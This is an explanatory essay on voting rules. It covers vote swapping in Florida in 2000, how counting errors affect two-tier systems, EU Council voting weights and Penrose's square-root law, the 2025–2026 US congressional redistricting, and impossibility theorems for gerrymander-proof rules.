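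Studies of total federal spending are less consistent. Some find that battleground states get more money and others don't, perhaps because Congress controls most of the budget. The bias toward these states is clearest where the president can act alone.

### Florida in 2000 and the vote-swapping sites

Honest voting is guaranteed to be best only when there are two candidates. In 2000 Ralph Nader ran for the Green Party against George W. Bush and Al Gore. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency, while 97,488 Floridians voted for Nader. Nader supporters there who preferred Gore to Bush would have gotten a better result if enough of them had voted for Gore.

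If all of Nader's Florida voters had chosen between Gore and Bush, Gore would have needed only 50.3% of them to win the state. The political scientists Michael Herron and Jeffrey Lewis later estimated from ballot records that about 60% would have preferred Gore and at least 40% Bush. Nader's voters favored Gore less strongly than many Democrats assumed, but Florida was so close that their votes still decided the result.

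In a safe state, by contrast, a Nader supporter could vote honestly without risk. Several websites used this difference to match Nader supporters in close states with Gore supporters in safe ones, and each promised to vote for the other's candidate. Each trade moved a Gore vote from a safe state to a close one, where it might affect the result, and left Nader's national total unchanged. That total mattered to his supporters because 5% of the national vote would have qualified the Green Party for federal campaign funds.

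Kivinen's exchanges between voters in different districts are bets that only one side can win. A Gore supporter and a Nader supporter could both gain from a swap, because the Gore supporter cared about who became president, while the Nader supporter also cared about the Greens' share of the vote. In a single national count, the same swap would leave every candidate's total unchanged. Under the interstate compact, a Nader supporter would still have to choose between Nader and Gore, because the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority.

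A week before the election, California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened to prosecute the operators of voteswap2000.com. They closed the site, and the founders of votexchange2000.com closed theirs after hearing of the threat. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected the websites and the swaps. The judges distinguished swapping votes from selling them because nobody received money and the agreements expressed political views. They accepted that California could act against fraud, but held that Jones's threat had restricted far more speech than preventing fraud required.

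The ruling binds nine western states. It doesn't make the promises enforceable, and because ballots are secret, nobody can check whether they were kept. A dishonest user could also have made the same promise to several partners and received several votes in exchange for one.

### How often small errors change the winner

Suppose that every voter tosses a coin and that a faulty count then flips each vote with probability ε. In a national majority vote, the margins before and after the errors have a correlation of 1 − 2ε. The formula used earlier for inversions in many equal districts then gives the probability that the wrong candidate wins:

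arccos(1 − 2ε)/π ≈ (2/π)√ε

If the count flips one vote in 10,000, the chance that the errors change the winner is 0.64%. This chance grows with the square root of the error rate because both the margin and the errors are random. With a million voters, the typical margin is about 1,000 votes. About 100 votes flip, but most of these errors cancel out, so the margin typically changes by about 20 votes, enough to overturn only the closest elections.

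In a two-tier rule with many large, equal states, each state's result is wrong with probability 0.64%. The states are then in the same position as voters whose ballots flip with that probability, so the formula applies a second time:

arccos(1 − 2 × 0.0064)/π ≈ 5.1%

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) derives the general result that the probability grows with the fourth root of ε. Making the count more accurate therefore helps a two-tier rule much less:

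| Votes flipped | National majority | Many equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.4% | 16.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.064% | 1.6% |

The last column gives the limit as the number of states grows. With 51 equal states and one flipped vote in 10,000, the probability is about 3.1%, still five times that of a national vote.

Steven Heilman's survey *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) presents the "majority is stablest" theorem, which assumes that votes are independent coin tosses and that errors occur at random. Among rules that give both candidates an equal chance and every voter only a small influence, majority rule is the least likely to have its result changed by errors, in the limit of a large electorate. The condition on influence is essential because a dictatorship is even more stable. Its result changes only if an error affects the dictator's ballot,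 which here has a probability of 0.01%.

Real elections are rarely as close as coin tosses, and random errors of this size would hardly ever matter. In Florida in 2000, randomly flipping one in 10,000 of the six million votes would typically have changed the margin by about 50 votes, far less than Bush's 537-vote lead. Errors that favour one side are more dangerous. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimate that a confusing ballot in Palm Beach County led more than 2,000 Gore supporters to vote for Pat Buchanan by mistake. Gore led the national popular vote by about 544,000, so the same mistake would not have changed the result of a national count.

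Deliberate tampering is also easier when a few votes can decide the result. Strömberg reports simulations in which a margin of 1,000 votes or fewer decides the election about 40 times as often under the Electoral College as under a national popular vote. He also notes that Trump, after losing the 2020 national popular vote by seven million, asked Georgia's secretary of state to find 11,780 votes. Winning Georgia alone wouldn't have been enough, but Trump lost Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes in total, and winning all three would have produced a 269–269 tie.

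Defenders of the Electoral College reply that state boundaries also limit the effect of fraud. If officials in a state that one party dominates invent 100,000 votes for that party, they gain nothing, because it would have won the state anyway. In a national count, all of those votes would add to the party's total. Under the present rule, fraud is useful in swing states, but there both parties usually hold important offices and watch each other. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin make this argument in a paper cited by Strömberg, who accepts that this is a real advantage.

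The same boundaries limit recounts. In 2000 the dispute stayed in Florida, whereas an equally close national vote could have led to disputes in every state, each with its own rules. The compact would not create a national recount, and it requires members to accept the official totals of other states, including those that haven't joined. This is a serious weakness if officials in any state falsify their count. But a national margin small enough for a recount to matter would be much rarer than a margin that small in a single decisive state, and fraud in a safe state would usually have to involve hundreds of thousands of votes to change the winner.

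## The Council of the European Union and square-root weights

The Council of the European Union adopts EU laws together with the European Parliament. Each member state sends one minister, who votes for the whole country even if its citizens are divided. The Council is the upper level of a two-tier rule, like the Electoral College.

In 1958 its predecessor had six members. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg was a dummy, like North Hempstead on Banzhaf's reading of the Nassau rule. Its vote could matter only if the others cast exactly 11 votes for a proposal, and their votes always added up to an even number. (If a proposal didn't come from the European Commission, the treaty also required four members in favour, and then Luxembourg could make a difference.)

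When the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 1 of 17 to 2 of 58. But it was no longer a dummy, because its votes could now complete a coalition that was one vote short of the new quota of 41. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) traces this "paradox of new members" to Steven Brams and Paul Affuso, who described it in 1976.

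### Two majorities at once

The present rule dates from 2014 and has no negotiated weights. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a page on its voting methods, about 80% of EU legislation passes under this rule. A proposal from the Commission needs the support of:

1. at least 55% of the member states, which means 15 of 27; and
2. states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

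The one exception is that a proposal passes without 65% of the population if fewer than four states withhold their support. An abstention counts as a vote against.

The Council updates the population figures every year. For 2026, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the threshold at 293.9 million of 452.2 million people. Germany, France and Bulgaria together have slightly more than 35% of the population, so without the exception they could block any proposal. With the 2026 figures, however, the exception changes the result in only 20 of the 134 million possible vote patterns.

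The rule is strategy-proof, because another vote in favour can never defeat a proposal. It isn't anonymous, because the 15 largest states can pass a proposal and the 15 smallest, with 14% of the population, can't. It isn't neutral either, because a proposal fails if 14 states support it and fails again if all 27 then switch sides. Both the current rule and the 1958 rule strongly favour the status quo. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) reports that only 13.2% of all possible coalitions can pass a proposal. In 1958, 14 of the 64 possible coalitions could, or 22%.

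No single set of weights can reproduce the present rule. With the 2026 populations, both of these coalitions win:

- the five largest and the ten smallest states (15 states with 71.6% of the population)
- all states except Germany, Italy, Czechia, Luxembourg and Malta (22 states with 65.7%)

If Luxembourg and Malta now move from the first coalition to the second, and Romania moves the other way, the first coalition has only 14 states and the second has only 61.7% of the population, so both lose. By the swap test, no weights can reproduce the Council's rule, because Luxembourg and Malta together help a proposal more than Romania does when it lacks states, but less when it lacks population.

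This also lets opponents bargain with each other. Suppose Luxembourg and Malta support a proposal, Romania opposes it, and the three agree to exchange votes. Luxembourg and Malta gain if the proposal has enough states but too little population. Romania gains if the proposal has exactly 15 states and more population than it needs. Each side may believe that its own case is more likely. Two governments alone can't make such a bargain, because the more populous state's vote always helps a proposal at least as much as the other's.

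A rule like this can always be described as several weighted rules that a proposal must pass at once. Without the exception for small blocking groups, two would be enough, one for states and one for population. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, studied the Council when it had 28 members and the exception affected only ten coalitions. They proved that those ten coalitions raise the number of weighted rules needed to at least seven, and challenged others to find the exact number. Ley and Merkert (2026), in *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule*, showed that it is eight. They know of no major political institution whose voting rule needs more.

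The lack of weights also means that two measures of power, Banzhaf power and the Shapley–Shubik index, can rank voters differently. Under a weighted rule, they always give the same order. Kovács and colleagues found that if Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia always voted together, they would have more Banzhaf power than Germany but a lower Shapley–Shubik index.

### Penrose's square root

Just after the Second World War, Lionel Penrose worked out a different way to weight countries, with the United Nations in mind. As in the Electoral College, a citizen's power is the chance of being pivotal at home multiplied by the country's power. If voters choose by coin toss, the first factor is proportional to 1/√N in a country with N voters. Each country's power must therefore be proportional to √N for citizens of all countries to have equal power, a result known as Penrose's square-root law.

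*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012) gives a second argument for square-root weights. When a minister votes yes, the citizens who disagree cancel out an equal number of those who agree, so the vote represents only the margin between the two sides. If N citizens each vote by coin toss, the average margin is about √(2N/π). If the whole population voted this way, the average margin would be about 7,300 people in Germany and 600 in Malta. Germany's margin is only 12 times Malta's, although its population is 145 times as large.

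They illustrate the danger of ignoring minorities with a union of seven states, in which a proposal needs more than half of the states and more than half of the population:

| States | Population of each (millions) | In favour in each (millions) | State's vote | Square-root weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small | 1 | 2/3 | yes | 1 |
| Three medium | 16 | 4 | no | 4 |
| One large | 49 | 25 | yes | 7 |

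Four of the seven states, with 52% of the population, vote yes, so the proposal passes although only 39% of citizens support it. With square-root weights it would get 10 of 22 votes and fail.

Square-root weights also produce inversions, so one example can't settle the matter. If 9 million people in each medium state support a proposal and nobody else does, the medium states pass it with 12 of the 22 votes, although only 27% of citizens support it. The double majority would reject it. Averages are better evidence than single examples. When citizens vote by tossing coins and each state is large, square-root weights with a quota of one half leave the fewest citizens on the losing side on average.

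### Why the quota matters

Giving states square-root weights doesn't guarantee them square-root power. If a proposal needed every vote, all states would have equal power whatever their weights. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, therefore looked for the quota at which each state's power matches its weight.

Let wᵢ be state i's share of the votes. If every government is equally likely to vote yes or no, the total share in favour averages one half, and its distribution is roughly a bell curve with standard deviation

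σ = ½√(w₁² + w₂² + … )

State i is pivotal when the other states' total falls within a range of width wᵢ just below the quota. The probability of this is approximately wᵢ times the height of the others' bell curve there. Leaving out a large state makes the curve for the remaining states narrower, which raises it near the middle and lowers it further out. Large states therefore have more power per vote than small ones if the quota is close to one half, and less if it is high. If the quota is one standard deviation above the middle, the narrowing barely changes the curve's height there, so power is almost exactly proportional to weight.

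With square-root weights, that quota is

q = ½ + σ = ½ × (1 + √(N₁ + N₂ + …) / (√N₁ + √N₂ + …))

The quota is 61.6% for the 2026 populations. Życzkowski and Słomczyński also suggest a simpler formula, ½ + 1/√(πM), which depends only on the number of states, M. It gives 60.9% for 27 states.

Journalists named the proposal the "Jagiellonian compromise" because it gave the largest states more power than the treaty then in force but less than the planned double majority. Poland proposed it at the 2007 Brussels summit. The other leaders chose the double majority, as *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) recounts.

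In the bell-curve approximation, raising the quota from 50% to 61.6% removes Germany's advantage of about 7% in power per vote over the smallest states, but it also reduces every citizen's power by about 40%, because close votes are rarer at the higher quota. The gain in equality does not justify that loss if equal power is the only reason for raising the quota. The change is easier to justify if governments want a supermajority anyway, and Życzkowski and Słomczyński note that they usually do.

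### Who gains from the present rule

The table compares the present rule with Penrose's standard. The Banzhaf figures, from Kovács and colleagues, use 2023 populations, and the other figures use 2026 populations. The last column divides each state's actual share of power by its square-root share, so a value above 1 means that the state's citizens have more power than they would if power were equal across citizens.

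| | Share of population | Share of Banzhaf power, present rule | Share under square-root rule | Present share ÷ square-root share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.5% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 1.23 |
| France | 15.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 1.12 |
| Spain | 10.9% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 1.01 |
| Poland | 8.3% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.93 |
| Czechia | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 0.82 |
| Ireland | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.91 |
| Malta | 0.13% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.11 |

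The population condition helps the largest states, and the condition on the number of states helps the smallest. Fifteen countries get less than their square-root share, from Ireland up to Poland, which had proposed the square-root alternative.

### Weights that follow the stakes

In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) consider citizens' welfare instead of their power, and look for the rule that gives the citizens of the whole union the largest expected benefit. This rule has the same form as the one for a hiring committee whose members have different stakes. Each state gets a weight, and the status quo stays in place unless the weighted votes for change reach a threshold.

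A state's weight is what its citizens can expect to gain, on balance, when their government gets its way. If every citizen gains or loses the same amount, this is the expected margin between the majority and the minority. For coin-toss voters, the margin grows with the square root of population, so this principle leads to the same square-root weights as Penrose's. If all citizens of a state always agree, the margin is the whole population, so weights should be proportional to population.

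The right threshold also depends on the stakes. It is half the total weight if unwanted changes do as much harm as wanted ones do good. It would be 65% if, for every state, the harm were almost twice the good. This difference in stakes is a more direct argument for a supermajority than the wish to match power with weight.

Real countries are somewhere between coin tosses and unanimity, but even a little agreement is enough to overturn the square root. Suppose that a shared national mood moves the level of support in each country up or down, typically by one percentage point, and that people otherwise still vote independently:

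| | Expected margin in Malta | Expected margin in Germany | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 600 | 7,300 | 12 |
| Coin tosses and a one-point mood | 9,200 | 1.3 million | 145 |
| Everyone agrees | 574,000 | 83.5 million | 145 |

The coin tosses of millions of people almost cancel out, but a shared mood doesn't. In this example, the mood matters more than the coin tosses in any country with much more than 2,500 people. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), which studies choices along a continuous scale, also finds that the best rule can switch very quickly from square-root to proportional weights as differences between countries grow.

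The election data used to criticize Banzhaf's Electoral College figures also support weights closer to proportional than the square root. If percentage margins shrink only with the 0.1 power of population, as Gelman, Katz and Bafumi roughly estimated, weights should grow with its 0.9 power. Germany should then have 88 times Malta's weight, instead of the 12 times that square-root weights give it. *Probabilistic Voting Models with Varying Speeds of Correlation Decay* (2022) also notes that slowly shrinking margins change the optimal weights.

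Życzkowski and Słomczyński reply that correlations vary from issue to issue and seem to weaken over time, so a lasting rule may as well assume none. But assuming zero correlation isn't neutral when such a small correlation changes the answer. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) offers a better approach, suggesting that a constitution should assume the same distribution of opinion in every country so that temporary differences don't affect the weights. The constitution can still take into account that people who share a language, a history and news media tend to think more alike than people in different countries.

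That paper favours making the Shapley–Shubik index proportional to population. By this standard Germany's present power is almost exactly right, since its index is 18.1% and its share of the population is 18.5%. Poland has too little power, with an index of 6.6% and 8.3% of the population, while Malta's index is more than six times its population share. Whether the present rule gives Germany too much power therefore depends on how much Germans are assumed to think alike.

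### Two kinds of equality

If each citizen's vote is an independent coin toss, citizens with equal power also have an equal chance of getting the result they want. When citizens of the same country tend to agree, equal power no longer guarantees equal chances. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports that if everybody in a country agrees, weights proportional to population give the largest total benefit, but treating citizens equally requires equal weights for all countries. Each citizen then wins exactly when their country does, so a Maltese citizen and a German citizen win equally often only if Malta and Germany do.

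The double majority makes more sense given these two aims. One of its conditions counts people and the other counts countries, and each is the right basis for weights under one of the aims. But the combination isn't necessarily optimal for either aim, and this reasoning doesn't justify the exact thresholds of 55% and 65%.

Opinions can also spread across borders. In *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, Kirsch and Toth (2021) use a model from physics in which each voter is drawn towards the opinions of others, at home and abroad. They choose weights that minimise the average squared difference between the weighted Council vote and the margin in a union-wide referendum.

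If countries vote independently of one another, the best weight is again the expected margin. If the pull is weak and equally strong everywhere, the best weight is a constant plus a term proportional to the square root of population. The constant, which helps small countries, arises because a government's vote is also a clue to opinion elsewhere in the union, and Malta's vote is as good a clue as Germany's. If the pull is strong and everyone is drawn together, all countries vote the same way and any weights work equally well. If there are instead two opposing camps of countries, only the difference between the camps' total weights matters.

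The result for a weak pull doesn't restore the case for square-root weights, because margins in that case still shrink almost as fast as with coin tosses. When people influence only their compatriots, the model's behaviour changes sharply at β = 1, where β is the strength of that influence. Below 1, the expected margin is about √(2N/(π(1 − β))). Above 1, most people settle on one side and the margin is proportional to N. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) develops ways to estimate β for each country and derives the corresponding weights. But using separate estimates would reward countries for being uniform, and somebody would have to decide which past votes to count.

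### New members and the veto

The number of states needed for a majority must be a whole number, so a change in membership can shift power in unexpected ways. When the United Kingdom left, 55% of the membership fell from 15.4 to 14.85 states, so the requirement fell from 16 to 15. Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018), in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, calculated that Poland's share of Banzhaf power rose by 29% while the eight smallest states lost power. If the requirement had stayed at 16, Malta would have gained 24% and Germany lost 3%. Under the Jagiellonian compromise, all 27 remaining members would have gained about 9%.

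Enlargement would have the opposite effect. If six Western Balkan countries joined, the EU would have 33 members but only 3.9% more people. A majority would need 19 states, or 57.6%, up from 55.6% today. Kovács and colleagues find that the smallest present members would gain power and the largest would lose it. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia then joined as well, a majority would need 20 of 36 states, again 55.6%, and every present member would have a smaller share of power than now. Germany's would fall from 12.2% to 10.1%. Ukraine would be fifth with 5.4%, ahead of Poland.

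Changing the two thresholds could make decisions easier to pass without much effect on the balance of power between states. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* finds combinations that raise the proportion of winning coalitions from 13.2% to 20.8% while changing no state's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 3.5% of its value. If changes of up to 5.5% are allowed, the proportion can reach 30.1%.

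Most recent proposals concern decisions that still require unanimity, including those on admitting new members. European Pravda's *How Brussels can overcome the abuse of the veto right* (2025) describes a plan by the researchers Blockmans and Berisha to move gradually to an "enhanced" qualified majority, so that members can't use their vetoes in national disputes with candidate countries. Slovenia and Germany had also proposed qualified majorities for steps in the accession process. According to bne IntelliNews' *The EU needs to change to stay geopolitically relevant*, opponents including Hungary, Greece and the Netherlands argue that smaller countries would lose influence over matters of national sovereignty.

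Under unanimity, a government can always block a proposal by voting no. Governments want to keep this certainty, but Banzhaf power doesn't measure it. It measures how likely a government is to be pivotal, which under unanimity happens only if the other 26 all vote yes. If each government votes by coin toss, the probability of that is 1 in 67 million. A majority rule makes a government pivotal far more often but takes away its certainty of blocking a proposal.

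A 2025 analysis by the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies concludes that small states are unlikely to accept such a change unless large ones offer them something in return, such as an adjusted qualified majority. In September 2026 the member states still had no consensus, although the Commission and the Parliament favoured more majority voting. Fakhurdinova, Tkachuk and Molotai (2026), in *Future of the European Union*, consider a treaty amendment unlikely. As alternatives in foreign policy, they point to abstentions that don't block a decision and to a "passerelle" clause, which lets national leaders introduce majority voting by unanimous decision, without amending the treaties.

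## Redrawing district lines in the United States

US states redraw their congressional districts at least once a decade, after the census, whereas a change to the EU Council's voting rule leaves the borders between members unchanged. In most states, the legislature draws the lines. Legislators know roughly how each neighbourhood votes, so they can choose lines that help their own party. This practice is called gerrymandering, after Elbridge Gerry, who was governor of Massachusetts in 1812 when the state created a district shaped like a salamander.

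### One set of votes and three maps

Twenty-five voters live in a square grid. The ten in the two left-hand columns prefer A, and the other fifteen prefer B. Each of five districts contains five neighbours, who elect one representative by majority. The numbers show which district each voter belongs to:

| Votes | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B B | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 1 1 1 4 |
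| A A B B B | 2 2 2 2 2 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 2 4 4 |
| A A B B B | 3 3 3 3 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 2 2 2 4 4 |
| A A B B B | 4 4 4 4 4 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 3 5 5 5 5 |
| A A B B B | 5 5 5 5 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 3 3 3 3 5 |
| Seats for A and B | 0–5 | 2–3 | 3–2 |

Map 1 spreads A's supporters so thinly that they lose every district by three votes to two, a technique called cracking. Map 3 packs nine of B's fifteen supporters into districts 4 and 5, and A wins each of the other three by three votes to two. A therefore gets 60% of the seats with 40% of the votes.

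As with nine voters in three districts, every voter does best to vote honestly under all three maps, but the district lines affect whose vote matters. If the five representatives then choose between A and B by majority, A wins under Map 3, and each of its nine supporters in districts 1 to 3 is pivotal. Under the other two maps, B wins and nobody is pivotal.

Those nine pivotal voters also make Map 3 fragile, since A loses its majority if any one of them changes his mind. Schaller (2026), in *Dumb and dummymander*, writes that mapmakers typically pack opponents into districts where they have 75% to 95% of the vote and give their own party about 55% elsewhere. The more seats a party tries to win, the thinner its margins become. Suppose a party has half the votes in a state with ten equal districts, and gets only 20% in each district where it packs its opponents:

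| Packed districts | Party's share in the other districts | Seats won | Seats after losing 5 points everywhere | Seats after losing 8 points everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 57.5% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 62.9% | 7 | 7 | 7 |

American commentators call a gerrymander that costs its own party seats a "dummymander".

### The new maps of 2025 and 2026

The US Supreme Court has required congressional districts to have equal populations since *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964). But it held in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that federal courts can't strike down a map for favouring a party.

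In July 2025 President Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw their map early to protect the party's narrow majority in the House of Representatives. In August the legislature adopted a map meant to flip five Democratic seats. A lower court concluded that the map probably discriminated against minority voters, but in December the Supreme Court voted six to three to let Texas use it, according to McDowell News' *Map Efforts March On*. California's voters retaliated by approving a map meant to flip five Republican seats, whereas Maine had only threatened to retaliate if Nebraska changed how it chose its electors.

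Several Southern states also drew new lines after the Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection for districts with large minority populations. ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026) estimates that about one in ten potential voters nationwide ended up in a different district.

State courts stopped two maps. Virginia's supreme court threw out a voter-approved map that could have given Democrats up to four more seats. PBS's *A state by state guide to the redistricting fight* reports that Democratic lawmakers had violated the state constitution in putting the proposal on the ballot. Missouri held its August primary under a new Republican map, and the state's supreme court then barred the state from using it again unless voters approved it in a November referendum. Federal judges objected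 that switching districts after a primary would violate the US Constitution. The US Supreme Court sided with the Missouri court in late September, so the state used its 2024 map in November.

Nine states used new maps in the November election:

| State | Origin of the map | Seats it was meant to gain | Targeted seats won by 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republican legislature, August 2025 | 5 Republican | 1 |
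| North Carolina | Republican legislature, October 2025 | 1 Republican | 0 |
| Ohio | state commission, October 2025 | 2 Republican | 0 |
| California | Democratic legislature and voters, November 2025 | 5 Democratic | 5 |
| Utah | state court, November 2025 | 1 Democratic | 1 |
| Florida | Republican governor and legislature, May 2026 | 4 Republican | 0, with 1 undecided |
| Tennessee | Republican legislature, 2026 | 1 Republican | 1 |
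| Alabama | Republican legislature, 2026 | 1 Republican | 0 |
| Louisiana | Republican legislature, 2026 | 1 Republican | undecided |

If every map had worked as planned, Republicans would have gained 15 seats and lost six, for a net gain of nine. In June, Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) projected that Democrats would need to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points to win a majority, up from 3.1 before the redrawing.

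Democrats still won at least 257 of the 435 House seats, their highest total since 2008. *Who won the redistricting war?* (Oppenheim, 2026) reports that two days after the election, Republicans had won two of the 15 districts they targeted and Democrats had held 11. Democrats had won all six of the districts they targeted.

### What the maps changed

Bisognano (2026), in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme*, declared the Republican redistricting effort an "utter and complete failure". He leads the National Democratic Redistricting Committee, which campaigned against the maps. By his provisional count, Republicans lost six seats in North Carolina and one in Texas. But comparing the results with the seats won in 2024 mixes the effect of the maps with that of a large national swing towards the Democrats. Isolating the effect of the maps requires estimating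 how many seats each party would have won with the 2026 votes under the old lines.

Within a week of the vote, the elections analyst Sean Trende tried this in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?* (2026). For North Carolina, he compared each district's result with its 2024 presidential vote and found a median swing of 17.4 points to the Democrats. The new map was meant to elect 11 Republicans and three Democrats, but it appeared to have elected four Republicans and ten Democrats. Applying the same swing to the old map also gives four Republicans and ten Democrats.

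His estimates for other states also differ from the simple seat count:

- In Texas, Republicans gained one seat and lost two. They would probably have lost the same two under the old map, without the gain.
- In Florida, the old map might have cost Republicans two more seats.
- In Tennessee, they gained a seat in Memphis but apparently lost one that the old lines would have protected.
- In California, a simple swing leaves Republicans with only five of their nine seats under the old map, so most of the Democratic gains didn't depend on the new one.
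- In Utah, the court's map gave Democrats one safe seat by concentrating their voters in Salt Lake City. Under the old map, three Republicans could have lost.

This method assumes that votes would have shifted by the same amount under any map. Trende concedes that new districts can attract different challengers, weaken incumbents and affect turnout, and he wrote before the states had counted every ballot. Later analyses reached similar conclusions. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) finds that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that the effort backfired only in North Carolina, and barely there. Overall, the redrawing seems to have helped Republicans, though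 they still lost their majority.

The maps could also gain Republicans more seats in later elections. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) reports early counts in which Democrats held five of the targeted seats by less than six percentage points, three in Florida and one each in North Carolina and Ohio. Republicans would have won all five if the margins had shifted six points in their favor.

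The comparison looks different if the baseline is a neutral map instead of the previous one. According to the New York Times analysis, Democrats might have come close to 290 seats, a two-thirds majority, if every state had drawn its districts without regard to party. They would have won nearly 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. Georgia didn't redraw its districts for 2026, so part of that difference comes from older gerrymanders. How fair a set of maps looks can also depend on how much support each party has. An Associated Press analysis in the Sentinel Colorado found that the Republicans' 220–215 majority in 2024 almost exactly matched the two parties' shares of the vote, with each party's advantages in some states offsetting the other's elsewhere.

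### Rules that no map can manipulate

Instead of restraining mapmakers, one could look for a voting rule that makes the lines irrelevant. Christopher Chambers stated the requirement precisely in *Consistent Representative Democracy* (2008). Apply the voting rule to everyone's ballots directly. Then divide the voters into districts, apply the rule inside each one, replace every voter's ballot with his district's choice, and apply the rule again. Chambers's condition, representative consistency, is that the two results must agree for every possible division:

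f(all ballots) = f(all ballots, each replaced by the choice of that voter's district)

Each district's choice counts once for every voter in it, so larger districts have more weight, but the option most voters prefer can still lose. Suppose three voters prefer A and two prefer B, so A would win a direct vote. If one A supporter shares a district with both B supporters, that district chooses B and counts for three votes. The other two A supporters form a district that counts for only two, so B wins.

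Chambers proved that, with two options, any rule that satisfies the condition, treats voters alike and respects unanimity must give one fixed option priority, as summarised by Bervoets and Merlin (2010) in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*. That option, which could be the status quo, wins if even one person votes for it.

The argument starts with two voters. When they disagree, the rule must pick one of the options, say B. By anonymity, B wins whenever any two voters disagree. In any larger group with supporters on both sides, one supporter of A and one of B can be put in a district together, with everyone else in a district of one. The pair chooses B, so the result is the same as if its A supporter had voted for B. Repeating this step turns every vote for A into a vote for B, and then B wins unanimously.

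This is the quota rule under which A needs every vote. No mapmaker can manipulate it, but one opponent can block a change that everyone else wants.

### Ties and more than two options

A neutral rule can avoid this bias towards one option only if it allows ties. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, studies rules that combine individual rankings, which may include indifference, into one ranking for society. He imposes four conditions:

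1. The rule satisfies representative consistency.
2. If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does society (weak Pareto).
3. The rule is anonymous.
4. The rule is neutral.

With two options, only one rule meets all four conditions. If everybody has the same preference, society adopts it, and otherwise the result is a tie. Indifference counts as disagreement, so if a million people want A and one person is indifferent, the result is a tie.

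The indifferent voter causes this because his vote would otherwise go to whichever side shared his district. Neutrality requires a tie when one person wants A and another wants B. If an A supporter and an indifferent voter together chose A, then by neutrality a B supporter and an indifferent voter would choose B. With one voter of each kind, the votes would become A, A, B if the indifferent voter shared a district with the A supporter, and A, B, B if he shared one with the B supporter. Both arrangements must give the same result, but neutrality requires them to give opposite results, so both would have to be ties.

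They can't be. If two voters support A and one supports B, the B supporter can be paired with one of the A supporters. Those two tie, so they count as indifferent. If an A supporter and an indifferent voter together chose A, the remaining A supporter would win over the other two one at a time, and A would win. An A supporter and an indifferent voter therefore can't choose A, and a similar argument shows that they can't choose B. They must tie, so any disagreement spreads until everybody counts as indifferent.

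Mori also considers a stronger version of the second condition: society must prefer A whenever at least one person prefers A and nobody prefers B. With two options, the only rules that satisfy both this condition and representative consistency are those that give one option priority. If the status quo has priority, one supporter is still enough to keep it, but indifferent voters no longer block a change.

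Mori's impossibility theorem says that with four or more options, no rule satisfies his four conditions. With three options, two rules do. One of them puts everybody's favourites jointly in first place, then everybody's favourites among the remaining options in second place, and so on. Mori shows how this rule fails with four options, w, x, y and z:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | w, x, z, y |
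| 2 | w, y, x, z |
| 3 | x, w, y, z |

When the three voters' rankings are counted directly, w and x share first place. Voter 1 prefers z to y and the other two prefer y to z, so y and z share second place. If voters 1 and 2 form a district, its ranking is w first, x and y tied for second, and z last. That ranking no longer reflects voter 1's preference for z over y, and society now ranks y above z.

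If voters instead have preferences over lotteries between the options, which also show how strongly they favour one option over another, the impossibility begins at three options. Each of the four conditions is necessary. Without anonymity, for example, society could rank all its members and let the highest-ranked person in any group decide for that group. District lines wouldn't matter, because the highest-ranked person in the country would decide for both his own district and the country.

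The theorem requires a voting rule to rank all the options instead of naming a winner, to work for groups of every size, and to be the same in the districts as in the country. It does not apply to societies that need only a decision between two options, but the rules left to them are hardly usable.

### When every district has one vote

Bervoets and Merlin drop some of these requirements. In their model the numbers of voters and districts are fixed, different districts may use different rules, and every district has one vote whatever its size. Suppose there are three A supporters, two B supporters and three districts, and majority rule applies. The mapmaker can choose the winner. If all three A supporters share a district and each B supporter has a separate one, B wins two districts to one. If two A supporters share a district with one B supporter and the other two voters each have a separate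 one, A wins two to one.

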